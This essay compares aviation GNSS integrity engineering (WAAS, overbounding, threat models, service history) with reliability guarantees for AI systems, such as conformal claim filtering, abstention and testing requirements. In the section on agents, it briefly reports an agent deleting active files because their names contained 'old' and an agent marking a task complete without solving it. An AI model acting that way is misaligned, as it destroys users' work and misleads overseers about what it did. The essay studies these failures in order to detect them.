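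Deleting a claim can also be dangerous. If a filter removes "unless you are pregnant" from advice about a medicine, the remaining text may contain no false statement and still cause harm. Chang and colleagues count such omissions as errors, and in their tests a pilot who repeats "climb to flight level 250 before ALPHA" as "climb to flight level 250" has made a high-risk mistake. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026) proposes a similar rule for a system that questions patients, with a larger penalty for leaving out a severe possible diagnosis than a mild one.

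The claims that pass the filter still have to be joined into readable text. Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 for this and assumed that it would not add or remove claims. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) objects that this step can introduce new fabrications after filtering.

### How much useful text survives

Mohri and Hashimoto tested GPT-4 on 50 questions from each of three datasets. Fewer than a third of its short biographies were free of false claims, and removing roughly half of the claims raised that share to about 80%. On real search queries, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, removing only a tenth produced a similar gain.

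In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) applied the method to newer models that search for documents before answering. The table gives their results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna with a 95% target.

| Dataset | Fully supported answers before filtering | Answers with any text left | Claims kept | Fully supported answers among those with text left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81% | 36% | 24% | 95% |
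| Natural Questions | 65% | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| TriviaQA | 85% | 51% | 43% | 96% |

On Natural Questions, 11% of the answers a user would see contained an unsupported claim, although the target allows 5%. The method still meets its target because 83% of the answers were empty and an empty answer counts as correct, which again shows the gap between joint and selective error rates. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), an earlier study by the same authors, had similar results with older models, where between 4% and 31% of claims remained after filtering at a 95% target.

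Part of this loss comes from the experiment's design. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on 30 questions at a time, so a 95% target set the cut-off at the highest-scoring unsupported claim in the calibration set. Their score measures how similar a claim is to the retrieved passages, and a claim with the wrong year may score almost as high as one with the right year. The model that wrote the claims also judged whether the documents supported them, so it may have missed some errors.

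A better score and a less strict target keep far more of an answer. In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 2,280 prompts. The answers contained 11,705 claims, and the paper compared several ways of handling the uncertain ones.

| Method | Claims kept | Share of kept claims with support |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 11,705 | 92.3% |
| Withhold whole answers | 7,365 | 98.3% |
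| Delete single claims | 10,823 | 98.8% |
| Delete or generalise single claims | 11,085 | 98.7% |

Withholding whole answers discarded more than a third of the claims, while deleting single claims discarded less than a tenth and left a slightly smaller share of errors. Generalising claims added little. Judging from the published figures, it kept almost the same number of detailed claims as deletion and added about 260 vaguer ones, about 17 of them unsupported. Huang and colleagues limited the error rate per claim, which is easier to meet than a limit on the share of answers containing any error. They also chose their thresholds on the same data they used to check them, so they do not present the result as a full guarantee.

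Generalising helped more in experiments by Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* Their system asks the model for a series of increasingly vague versions of each uncertain claim and uses the most detailed one whose confidence is above the threshold. They measure detail by how far a claim narrows down the possibilities:

information = 1 − ln(number of people who fit the claim) / ln(number of all people)

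"Born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28, based on counts from the Wikidata database. The error rate was about 21% lower with generalising than with deletion for biographies, and about 13% lower for questions on other subjects, averaged over the range of detail that both methods could retain.

Goren and colleagues illustrate the idea with a 2023 demonstration of Google's Bard chatbot. Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but the first were taken nearly two decades earlier. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost roughly $100 billion in market value after the launch. The less specific claim that the telescope had taken pictures of such planets would have been true. Under the information formula, leaving out "first" would be a small loss of detail, even though that was the costly part of the answer.

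In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) check whether the filtered text contains enough correct information to answer the original question, because the number and detail of the surviving claims do not show this. They found that strict targets often left nothing, or nothing useful. A small model built to judge whether one text supports another matched or outperformed much larger language models at scoring claims, so better filtering does not necessarily require a bigger model.

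### Who takes over after an abstention

When a navigation system raises an alarm during an approach, the crew can fly a missed approach, which pilots rehearse. When an AI system abstains, the question may be left with a doctor who has time to examine the patient, or with a member of the public who has nobody else to ask. The confidence-target rule treats the harm done by abstaining as known, but that harm depends on who takes over. If a system's uncertain answers are wrong 20% of the time and the person who takes over is wrong 30% of the time, abstaining adds errors. If a system refers 400 questions a day to staff who can handle 100, 300 will go unanswered.

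In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues (2025) tested 23 pilots in flight simulator scenarios modelled on real accidents at a mountain airport. The control group could ask questions of Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 language model with access to the aircraft's manuals and other aviation material. The other group had LISA, a program that compares the aircraft's state with past accidents and gives short spoken and written warnings without being asked.

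In the first scenario, the engine was losing power and the right decision was to reject the take-off. Every pilot in the control group took off and crashed, while 80% of those with LISA avoided the accident. In the second, the engine worked, but hot, thin air and high terrain made the climb difficult. All the pilots with LISA climbed to safety, compared with 4 of the 11 in the control group.

Nine of those 11 did not use the language model in the second scenario, which Arnold and colleagues attribute to frustration and lost trust after the first. The other two asked how to set the wing flaps, received wrong advice and crashed. The advice matched what most pilots learn on training aircraft, so it confirmed a mistake they were already inclined to make.

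An abstention would have spared those two pilots the wrong advice but left them with their own judgement. That was a poor fallback here, since five of the nine pilots who relied on theirs also crashed. LISA's warnings were instructions, such as which runway to avoid or when to raise the landing gear.

The experiment did not separate the effects of timing and accuracy, because LISA differed from the language model in both. It also did not include an assistant that abstained or measure how pilots respond to repeated false alarms. It did show how quickly people can stop consulting an assistant that has not helped them, and a system that often declines to answer might lose its users in the same way.

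The opposite reaction is also a risk. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists two problems for systems in which a person approves an AI model's actions: approval fatigue, when people tire of the requests and stop examining them, and automation bias, when they trust the machine too readily. Either problem can make a timely warning ineffective.

### Time to alert for agents

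For a single answer, timing is usually simple because the system can finish its checks before it displays anything. Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a file system, are harder to protect. Syed and colleagues point out that agents act far more often than a person checks on them, and that an error that would be easy to correct in a chat can become an action that is hard to reverse. In one of their examples, an agent deletes active files because the filenames contain "old".

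An alert about an AI agent's error must come before the agent's next action that nobody can undo. A limit in seconds would not suit an agent, because a deletion can take much less than 6 seconds. A wrong assumption at step 3 does no lasting harm if an alert comes before the agent sends a payment at step 15. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, but a developer can make an agent wait before every deletion, payment or message until a check has finished.

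Both kinds of error accumulate over a task. If each of 20 steps has an independent 1% chance of an undetected error, 18% of tasks will contain at least one. If the check also stops 2% of harmless steps, it will interrupt a third of otherwise faultless tasks. Reserving the strictest checks for irreversible steps reduces the interruptions, but those checks must then also detect errors from earlier steps.

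An alert must also reach someone. Syed and colleagues list another failure, in which an agent marks a task as complete without solving it. A user who reads only the agent's final message would not notice the failure. The software that runs the tools can record an obstacle, such as a missing file, and a warning based on that record would not depend on what the model writes.

### Suspending some outputs and keeping others

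A receiver can exclude one satellite and continue with the rest. The Attribute Reliability Monitor, which Mousist (2026) describes in *Behavioural Self-Monitoring for Autonomous Earth Observation Agents*, applies a similar idea to a model with several outputs. Mousist, an engineer at the satellite manufacturer Thales Alenia Space, tested it on a small model that estimates how much of a thermal satellite image shows water, clouds, land, ice or snow, and two kinds of cloud shadow.

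The monitor puts the same request to the model in six different wordings and measures how much the six estimates for each output differ. It expresses the disagreement as z, the number of standard deviations above its normal level, and keeps a running total C for each output:

new C = max(0, old C + z − 0.25)

Ordinary fluctuations mostly cancel out, but a lasting increase in disagreement makes the total grow. The monitor suspends the output when C exceeds 14.54, a threshold Mousist chose to give a 5% chance of any false alarm over 675 normal images. If disagreement rose by one standard deviation and stayed there, the alarm would come after 20 images.

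Mousist then added gradually stronger stripes to the images. The monitor suspended three of the six outputs, and all three had become less accurate. The average error for ice and snow, for example, rose from 2.7 to 20.3 percentage points. The error for clouds also rose, from 12.8 to 15.0 points, but the monitor raised no alarm. When Mousist blurred the images instead, the monitor suspended the ice and snow output although its average error had fallen slightly. Like other agreement checks, the monitor misses errors that all the answers share.

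The monitor also sets no maximum time to alert. In the test with stripes, it suspended the land output only at about the 430th altered image. That may be soon enough for a slow change in a sensor, but not for an agent about to take an irreversible step. Unlike a receiver that has excluded a satellite, the monitor gives no error bound for the outputs it leaves in use. Mousist leaves the fallback to the system that uses the outputs. That system could switch to another model, request a further check or restrict the operations that depend on the suspended output.

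## Can a one-in-ten-million failure rate be shown?

Nobody has shown by counting failures that satellite navigation meets aviation's permitted failure rate. Suppose each approach has an independent probability p of a dangerous error without a warning. The chance of seeing none in n approaches is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If n approaches pass without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 3/n, so showing a rate of 10⁻⁷ or lower would take about 30 million approaches without a failure.

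Walter, Enge and DeCleene (2012), in *Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel*, explain why the figure has to be so small. Commercial aircraft make more than ten million landings a year in the United States. Only a small fraction are instrument landings in poor visibility, but allowing a higher failure rate could still noticeably raise the accident rate. Intuition is a bad guide because even a busy pilot flies only tens of thousands of approaches in a career. Even a fault that starts only once a century has about a 1 in 21 million chance of starting during a given 150-second approach, which is nearly half of the 10⁻⁷ allowed.

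Engineers reach 10⁻⁷ by multiplying larger probabilities. In the earlier example with five instruments, the probability of a fault was 5 × 10⁻⁴ and the probability that a fault led to an excessive error was 2 × 10⁻⁴. Evidence for each of these is easier to find than direct evidence for 10⁻⁷. The calculation requires a trustworthy model of ordinary errors, a complete list of faults and a defensible prior probability for each fault.

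### Overbounding

An overbound is a simple error distribution chosen to be at least as pessimistic as the real one. Bruce DeCleene of the FAA introduced the standard version in 2000. Let F(x) be the probability that the real error is below x, and G(x) the same probability under the overbound. The definition, as Maliet, Mimouni and colleagues (2025), in *Wide-Sense CDF Overbounding for GNSS Integrity*, give it, is:

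G(x) ≥ F(x) for x < 0, and G(x) ≤ F(x) for x ≥ 0

At any distance from zero, on either side, the overbound therefore puts at least as much probability farther out as the real distribution does.

Engineers set a bound for each pseudorange, but the pilot needs one for the position. The vertical error is a weighted sum of the pseudorange errors, with weights s that depend on where the satellites are in the sky. If the overbounds are normal distributions with standard deviations σ and the errors are independent, the overbound for the vertical error is also normal, with standard deviation:

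σ(vertical) = √(s₁²σ₁² + s₂²σ₂² + … + sₙ²σₙ²)

A WAAS receiver calculates its vertical protection level by multiplying the standard deviation of the vertical error by 5.33, because a normally distributed error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations about once in ten million times. For a set of eight satellites that Walter and colleagues describe, the standard deviation is 6.25 metres, which gives a vertical protection level of 33.3 metres.

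DeCleene proved that the position bound is valid if the errors are independent and if the real distributions and the overbounds are all symmetric, with a mean of zero and a single peak. Without these conditions, the bound can fail. Suppose each pseudorange error is zero half of the time and positive the rest of the time, with the same right-hand tail as a normal distribution of standard deviation σ. That normal distribution satisfies both inequalities. But the errors never cancel, so 20 of them add up to 8σ on average. The overbound for the sum has a standard deviation of only 4.5σ, so it gives a probability of about 4% that the sum exceeds 8σ, when this actually happens roughly half of the time.

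Real errors do not meet DeCleene's conditions exactly. Inside GNSS's *Can Analytical Techniques Guarantee That GNSS Errors Are Bounded Under Rare Conditions?* points out that reflections and atmospheric delays can make the two tails of the error distribution differ in shape. Errors on different satellites are almost never independent, because the signals pass through related parts of the atmosphere and bounce off the same surroundings. The article concludes that engineers can only assume or assert that the conditions hold.

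### Why heavy tails are dangerous

Large errors are often more common than a normal distribution predicts. Walter and colleagues attribute this mainly to mixing errors from quiet days with errors from disturbances, which have a wider distribution. They illustrate this with 2,900 simulated errors with a standard deviation of 1 and 100 with a standard deviation of 2.

All 3,000 errors together have a standard deviation of about 1.05, so an engineer who fitted a normal distribution to them would put the 10⁻⁷ bound at 5.6. But about one in 5,800 errors from this mixture exceeds 5.6, roughly 1,700 times as many as intended. The engineer would probably not see this in the data, since a sample of 3,000 has a 60% chance of containing no error that large. A normal overbound would need a standard deviation of 1.75 to remain valid down to a probability of 10⁻⁷.

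More data help only up to a point, because the mix of errors changes over time. This makes it important to know what physically causes an error. Signal reflections are worse for satellites near the horizon, for example, so engineers can group the data by elevation and model each group separately. They also have to collect data in the worst conditions, such as the peak of the 11-year solar cycle.

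### What newer bounds gain

Maliet and colleagues drop the requirements of symmetry and a single peak. Their wide-sense overbound is still a normal distribution that satisfies the two inequalities, but the receiver multiplies the protection level by a safety factor. They calculated this factor from one-sided errors like those in the example above, which never cancel. The factor for a multiplier of 5 standard deviations is 1.14 with 10 independent error sources, 1.26 with 20 and 1.84 with 100.

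They tested the method on five days of GPS and Galileo data from a station in France. With the factor for 20 sources included, the bound was generally wider than those from more complicated methods, and it came close to one of them only at very strict risk levels. The method is simpler and makes weaker assumptions, but it still requires the errors to be independent.

A normal distribution wide enough to bound a heavy tail is much too wide in the middle. To get a tighter bound, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors*, use a Cauchy distribution, which has a sharp peak, for the middle and a normal distribution for the tails. In a simulation, this reduced the average vertical protection level by 15% compared with DeCleene's method. With an hour of data from Hong Kong, the reductions were 21% and 47% compared with two existing methods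 for asymmetric errors.

The Hong Kong protection levels are calculated for a risk of 10⁻⁹, but the error distribution comes from 4,562 samples. Even if those samples were independent, they could not establish a failure rate below about 7 × 10⁻⁴. Below that rate, the bound depends on the assumption that the tail of the error distribution falls as fast as that of a normal distribution. Inside GNSS calls this assumption very optimistic.

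### The WAAS Integrity Performance Panel

In late 1999, concerns arose about the design of WAAS and the plan for proving it safe. The FAA set up a panel of experts from government, industry and Stanford University, which first met in early 2000. In its first two years, the panel changed several components because nobody could adequately show that they met the integrity requirement.

Walter and colleagues, who took part in this work, consider threat models its most important lesson. A threat model describes what a fault does, how large its effect can be and how likely it is. The panel's list includes satellite clocks, the upper atmosphere, snow around a ground antenna and software errors in the ground receivers. It also includes a loss of alignment between two parts of a satellite's signal, which nobody had seen on the main civil GPS signal as of 2012, although it had happened on other satellite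 signals. Engineers must show that WAAS keeps the risk from each threat within that threat's share of the risk budget.

The panel also decided that the requirement applies to every approach, not just on average. Solar storms are certain to happen, so WAAS must meet the 10⁻⁷ limit during them too. Engineers may factor in the rarity of storms only for the short period between a storm's start and its detection by WAAS.

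The panel assumed that a fault slightly too small to detect might be present, whereas ordinary differential GPS systems operate as if nothing is wrong until a check fails. WAAS therefore broadcasts error estimates about three times as large as fault-free conditions would require.

A good record at monitoring stations did not satisfy the panel either. In the example with eight satellites, a 25-metre error on one satellite moves the computed height by 4 metres, well within the protection level of 33.3 metres. If the receiver loses a different satellite near the horizon, the same error moves the height by 50 metres and exceeds the new protection level of 48.6 metres. WAAS therefore checks the individual ranges as well as the position, and a 25-metre error in a range is easy to detect because it is more than ten standard deviations.

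The panel's conclusions depend partly on judgement. Walter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know a real error distribution down to 10⁻⁷. Experts have to accept a model of it on the basis of physics, data and simulations.

### Service history, commitments and monitoring

ARAIM also needs evidence for its fault priors. *Advanced RAIM* says that an analysis of three years of service history was one of the most important parts of the approval of WAAS for LPV-200. A constellation of 30 satellites provides 30 satellite-years of evidence about single-satellite faults every year, but evidence about faults that affect the whole constellation accumulates more slowly.

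Suppose a constellation has no such fault in three years. The 95% upper bound on its fault rate is then one a year. If each fault lasted an hour, the constellation could be faulty for 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ of the time. That is 11 times the prior of 10⁻⁵ used in the numerical example for ARAIM's reference algorithm. It would take 34 years without a fault to support that prior.

This calculation also assumes that faults will be as rare in future as in the past. *Advanced RAIM* concludes that even if they were, service history could not guarantee low prior fault probabilities, so published commitments from the operators are essential. An operator must limit how often faults begin, how long they last and how large ordinary errors are. The limit on duration matters because the share of time spent with a fault is the rate of faults multiplied by their average duration.

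Operators can also miss a commitment, as GPS narrowly did in 2023. According to *Advanced RAIM*, operators are unlikely to accept liability when this happens, so aviation authorities have to decide whether to trust them.

Offline monitoring is a check on the commitments. The FAA analyses WAAS every quarter, and the results can lead engineers to change constants in its safety algorithms, such as the assumed probability of a satellite fault. Britain's aviation regulator publishes similar reports on GPS. One of them, GMV's *Integrity and Continuity Analysis* (2026), plots horizontal errors above 3 metres and vertical errors above 9 metres on separate charts, where the far more numerous small errors do not obscure them.

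### The field record of WAAS

The FAA has recorded no hazardously misleading events since August 2000, but this does not prove a failure rate of 10⁻⁷. A monitoring site operating from then until the end of 2025 would have recorded about 5.3 million periods of 150 seconds. If those periods were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. Several dozen independent sites would bring the bound below 10⁻⁷, but the real sites are not independent because they track many of the same satellites through the same storms. The record also averages over quiet and disturbed days, and over many upgrades to the system.

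The margin between vertical error and protection level is wide even at Barrow, Alaska. In the last quarter of 2025, the FAA found that 95% of vertical errors there were below 1.96 metres, while the 99th-percentile vertical protection level was 33.7 metres.

WAAS also stops providing the service when conditions are bad enough. The FAA (2026) reports that the continental United States and Alaska lost precision-approach service from 19 to 21 January 2026 because of disturbances in the upper atmosphere. On 21 January, the system's extreme storm detector tripped and caused an extended loss of vertical guidance. The integrity record covers only the times when WAAS declared its service usable, so the record is clean partly because WAAS abstains.

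### How many cases an AI system would need

The same arithmetic applies to an AI developer who relies on test cases alone. For each permitted failure rate α, the table compares the smallest calibration set that gives a finite conformal interval (1/α − 1 cases) with the number of error-free test cases needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than α.

| Permitted failure rate | Calibration cases for a finite interval | Test cases without an error |
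|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99,999 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 9,999,999 | 30 million |

The calibration figures are smaller because the conformal guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. With the smallest possible set, the cut-off is the largest score in it, and the real failure rate has a 37% chance of being above the target.

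*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a guarantee for the one calibration set that a developer has. It addresses engineering problems such as predicting the probability of structural failure in each region of an aircraft, where the data for some regions are sparse. Dividing the data makes the shortage worse, because a developer would need 100 times as many cases to show a rate of 10⁻⁷ separately in 100 kinds of situation.

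Someone also has to check the answers, and checking 30 million at one a minute would take 250 years of full-time work. If the answer key had one mistake per thousand questions, a perfect model would appear to make 30,000 errors.

A developer who multiplies two probabilities still needs this much testing if both must come from tests. Suppose a model gets 1% of questions wrong and a separate check misses one in 1,000 of those errors, which gives a joint rate of 10⁻⁵. To show that the check is that good, the developer needs it to catch about 3,000 wrong answers without missing any. Collecting that many takes about 300,000 questions, as many as testing the joint rate directly. A satellite receiver avoids this testing because it can calculate the chance of missing a fault without waiting for faults to happen.

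Butler and Finelli reached similar conclusions about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They argued that such testing would take far too long, and that redundant programs do not solve the problem because they may fail together.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much confidence a record with no failures justifies. Suppose someone initially considers every failure probability between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n successes and no failures, the probability that the next m cases also succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Ten million correct answers in a row would therefore justify only about 50% confidence that the next ten million will all be correct.

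### Extending the tail beyond the data

Pasche and colleagues use extreme value theory to obtain finite conformal intervals from much smaller calibration sets. Their method replaces the ranking of the largest scores with a curve:

1. Choose a high threshold u that only a small share q of the calibration scores exceed, such as 5%.
2. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which those scores exceed u. It has a scale s and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail.
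3. Extend the curve to the score that should be exceeded with probability α:

cut-off = u + (s/ξ) × [(q/α)^ξ − 1]

4. Use the upper end of a confidence interval for this cut-off, to allow for errors in the fit.

In theory, the tails of most distributions approach this curve as the threshold rises. However, the shape parameter ξ is hard to estimate and has a large effect on the cut-off. The table gives the cut-off from step 3 when 5% of the scores exceed 10 and the scale is 2.

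| Shape ξ | Cut-off for α = 10⁻⁴ | Cut-off for α = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 35 | 138 |
| 0.3 | 46 | 345 |

With 1,000 calibration cases, only 50 scores exceed the threshold, and the standard error of ξ is about 0.17, so the data could hardly distinguish between these three rows.

In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases and failure rates down to 10⁻⁵, the cautious version in step 4 reached the required coverage, on average, in nearly every setting. Using the cut-off from step 3 directly often gave too little coverage. In the most extreme setting, with 1,000 cases and α = 10⁻⁵, the preferred method for computing the confidence interval had numerical problems in 85% of the repetitions.

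Pasche and colleagues then forecast the next day's flow of the river Aare in Bern, which has caused several major floods. They trained the forecasting models on data from 1939 to 1951, calibrated on the next ten years and tested the intervals on the following 38. They gave more weight to calibration days from the same season, since floods are more common in late spring and summer. For a permitted failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ordinary conformal prediction gave infinite intervals. The new method gave finite ones, and the flow exceeded them less often than permitted, whichever forecasting model they used. On 25 July 1973, the river rose above a neural network's 99.99% limit but stayed within the new method's interval.

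This is encouraging but limited evidence. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce an average of only 1.4 failures in 38 years of daily forecasts. Even a test with no failures would give an upper bound on that rate of about 2 in 10,000. The researchers also left out all data after 1999 because the river's behaviour had changed substantially.

The method lacks the finite-sample guarantee of conformal prediction. Pasche and colleagues note that no method can provide such a guarantee beyond the range of the data without further assumptions about the distribution. Overbounding lacks it too, because it also assumes the shape of the tail beyond the observed data. Satellite engineers can support that assumption with the physics of clocks and the atmosphere, but there is no comparable theory of how large a neural network's errors can become.

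Extrapolation also needs errors that vary in size, like those in river levels or positions. If a test marks each of a language model's answers only as right or wrong, it provides no error sizes from which to extrapolate.

### A service history for a model that keeps changing

Developers replace leading language models every few months. A hospital that verified 1,000 answers a day would collect about 180,000 cases in six months. If none contained an error, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. The hospital would have to start again with the next model, because newer versions are not always more reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, had a higher hallucination rate than an earlier version.

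WAAS changes too, but slowly. The FAA plans to introduce its dual-frequency service in three stages between about 2026 and 2028. An AI developer could similarly promise to keep a version unchanged for several years so that its users could build up a record, but the users would have to forgo the improvements in newer models.

Like a satellite operator, a developer could also publish a maximum rate of specified severe errors for one kind of task, and say how quickly it would withdraw a version after someone found a serious fault. An independent body could test each version on new questions. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would be practical to check, since 3,000 cases without a severe error would support it. A promise of 1 in 10 million would need some justification other than tests, such as an understanding of why the model fails.

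Evidence about some checks can still apply after the model changes. A proof checker applies the same rules to every proof, so years of use are evidence about the checker no matter which model wrote the proofs. A probe that reads a model's internal state lacks this advantage because the developer has to refit it for each new model.

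## Does the guarantee hold in unusual cases and under attack?

A failure rate that is correct on average can greatly understate the risk for some users. Suppose 95% of the questions a model receives are easy, with a 1% error rate, and the other 5% are hard, with a 60% error rate. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 4%, so the model meets a 5% limit. But anyone who asks only hard questions will get more wrong answers than right ones. Conformal prediction can have this problem because its guarantee holds on average over cases.

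### What WAAS may average over

For each WAAS approach, under all foreseeable conditions, the probability that the error exceeds the protection level must be no more than 10⁻⁷. A single approach either goes wrong or does not, so engineers imagine a very large number of users in essentially the same conditions and apply the limit to the share whose error would exceed the protection level. Walter and colleagues write that one airport may not have less integrity just because an aircraft hundreds of miles away has more than it needs.

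Engineers may average over a dangerous condition only if it is rare and nobody can predict or observe it. If a pilot might encounter it repeatedly, for example by flying to the same airport at the same time each day, the system has to meet the limit under that condition. Under this rule, the developer in the example could average over the hard questions only if nobody could identify them beforehand. If most of them were about rare diseases, those questions would need their own limit.

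### Why no method can promise coverage in every case

Ideally, a conformal interval would have 95% coverage for every individual case. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. With 95% coverage on average, the predictions could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for older patients.

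Earlier work had shown that if patients differ in some continuous measurement, a method that guarantees 95% coverage for each possible patient without assumptions about the data must produce intervals of infinite average length. The calibration set almost certainly contains nobody with exactly the new patient's measurements. Other patients are informative only if similar people respond similarly, which such a method cannot assume. A trivial method meets the requirement but tells the doctor nothing. It outputs an interval containing every possible number 95% of the time and an empty interval the other 5%.

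Barber and colleagues therefore considered a weaker promise of 95% coverage in any group that contains at least 10% of patients. A developer can achieve this with 99.5% coverage overall. The misses then affect at most 0.5% of all patients, so even if they all fell in a group containing 10% of patients, they would affect only 5% of that group. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better if the promise must hold for every conceivable group. With the same approach at aviation's failure rates, a limit of 10⁻⁷ in every group that makes up 1% of cases would require a rate of 10⁻⁹ overall, and demonstrating that would take about three billion test cases without an error.

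Naming the groups in advance makes the problem much easier. If they do not overlap, the developer can calibrate each one separately. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, also allow overlapping groups, such as women, people over 65 and people with diabetes. One version of their method uses some randomness to reach exactly the target coverage in every group. The version without randomness can exceed the target, but by no more than:

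number of groups / [(n + 1) × share of cases in the group]

With 20 groups, 1,000 calibration cases and a group that contains 5% of cases, this limit is 40 percentage points, so for a 90% target the formula allows 100% coverage, which would mean needlessly wide intervals. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that the method's prediction sets were much larger than necessary. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to groups that depend on the true answer as well as the input, such as patients who turn out to have a particular disease.

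The WAAS guarantee does not cover every detail of an approach either. For example, Walter and colleagues reject a group of all users whose receiver noise happens to be extreme in the worst direction, because nobody could identify its members. WAAS engineers define conditions by time, place and the satellites in view, then use physics and data to model the errors in each. The impossibility result does not apply to WAAS because its engineers make assumptions about the error distribution.

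### Abstention can widen the gaps between groups

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that declining to answer when confidence is low often helps least where a model is weakest. They tested classifiers on five datasets of photographs, chest X-rays and text, in which models tend to rely on misleading cues. One task was to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors commonly treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, including some not yet diagnosed.

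On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, Jones and colleagues raised the confidence threshold until the model answered only half of the questions. The error rate fell from 35% to 25% in the worst group and from 23% to 5% in the second-worst, so the worst group went from one and a half times the other's error rate to five times. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour in photographs, the worst group's error rate rose as the model answered fewer questions, because in that group the model was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident.

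Jones and colleagues tested whether the gaps were a side effect of answering less by distributing the same numbers of right and wrong answers without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse than this baseline on the worst groups, which had a disproportionate number of confident errors. When the team trained the models to be about equally accurate in every group before any abstention, raising the threshold helped all the groups. That training requires a group label for each example, which developers do not always have.

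### When new questions differ from the calibration set

The conformal proof assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. If the share of hard questions in the opening example rose from 5% to 50%, the error rate would rise from 4% to 30.5%, even with the same model and the same error rate on each kind of question.

The guarantee can also fail when the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, varied quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most probable output. Operators often change these settings after calibration. They ran eight language models with up to 7 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with a coverage target of 90%.

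| Settings used for calibration | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| Same as in use | 90.2% |
| Different, average over the alternatives | 63.9% |
| Different, worst alternative | 50.8% |

A low temperature did the most damage. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Halving the temperature squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, which gives 78%, 20% and 2%. A prediction set that includes every option rated at 8% or more would then shrink from three options to two. If the third option is correct, the set no longer contains it, even though the order of the options has not changed.

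With other models and datasets, the same kind of mismatch did little harm or produced more coverage than intended, so a developer cannot correct for it with a fixed margin. A developer who knows the settings in use can recalibrate. Otherwise, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest listing the possible settings, calibrating separately for each, and using the highest cut-off. This makes the prediction sets larger but preserves the guarantee for every setting on the list. As with ARAIM's list of fault modes, the method does not protect against anything left off.

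Filters that remove doubtful claims from an answer have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues calibrated one on 50 human-checked examples from GPT-4 and applied it to answers from smaller models. The share of answers with no false claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was strict, and the drop was largest for mathematics. Some methods of scoring claims still appeared to meet the target, but they discarded many more true claims and did not meet it consistently with other models.

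Recalibration restores the error rate, but it does not restore a score's ability to separate good cases from bad ones. A probe trained on SelfAware's unanswerable questions ordered nearly all pairs correctly on SelfAware, but only 65% to 70% when Wagner applied it to CREPE's false assumptions. A probe trained on CREPE did little better, so the drop came mostly from the harder task. A new threshold for CREPE could meet the original error limit, but the system would have to abstain much more often.

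### Weighting the calibration cases

If a developer knows how the mix of questions has changed, the calibration set can still be useful. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced a method that gives each calibration case a weight:

weight = how common such cases are now / how common they were in calibration

If hard questions go from 5% to 50% of the total, each hard calibration case gets a weight of 10 and each easy one a weight of 0.53. The method then sets the cut-off from the weighted scores. Gibbs and Candès (2021) point out in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* that this requires the weights to be accurate and the relationship between questions and correct answers to stay the same. If new research changes the recommended dose of a drug, reweighting old questions will not correct the error. Weights also cannot help with a kind of question that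 was missing from the calibration set.

Weighting also makes the calibration set less informative. A common rule of thumb for its effective size is:

effective size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the example, weighting makes the 1,000 calibration cases only about as informative as 190 unweighted ones. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that actual coverage therefore varies more from one calibration set to another. Weighting also raises the lowest failure rate the method can achieve with a finite interval. The method treats the new case as if its score were infinitely high, and a hard question now has a weight of 10 out of a total of 1,010. The interval is therefore infinite for any permitted failure rate below about 1%, compared with 0.1% without weights.

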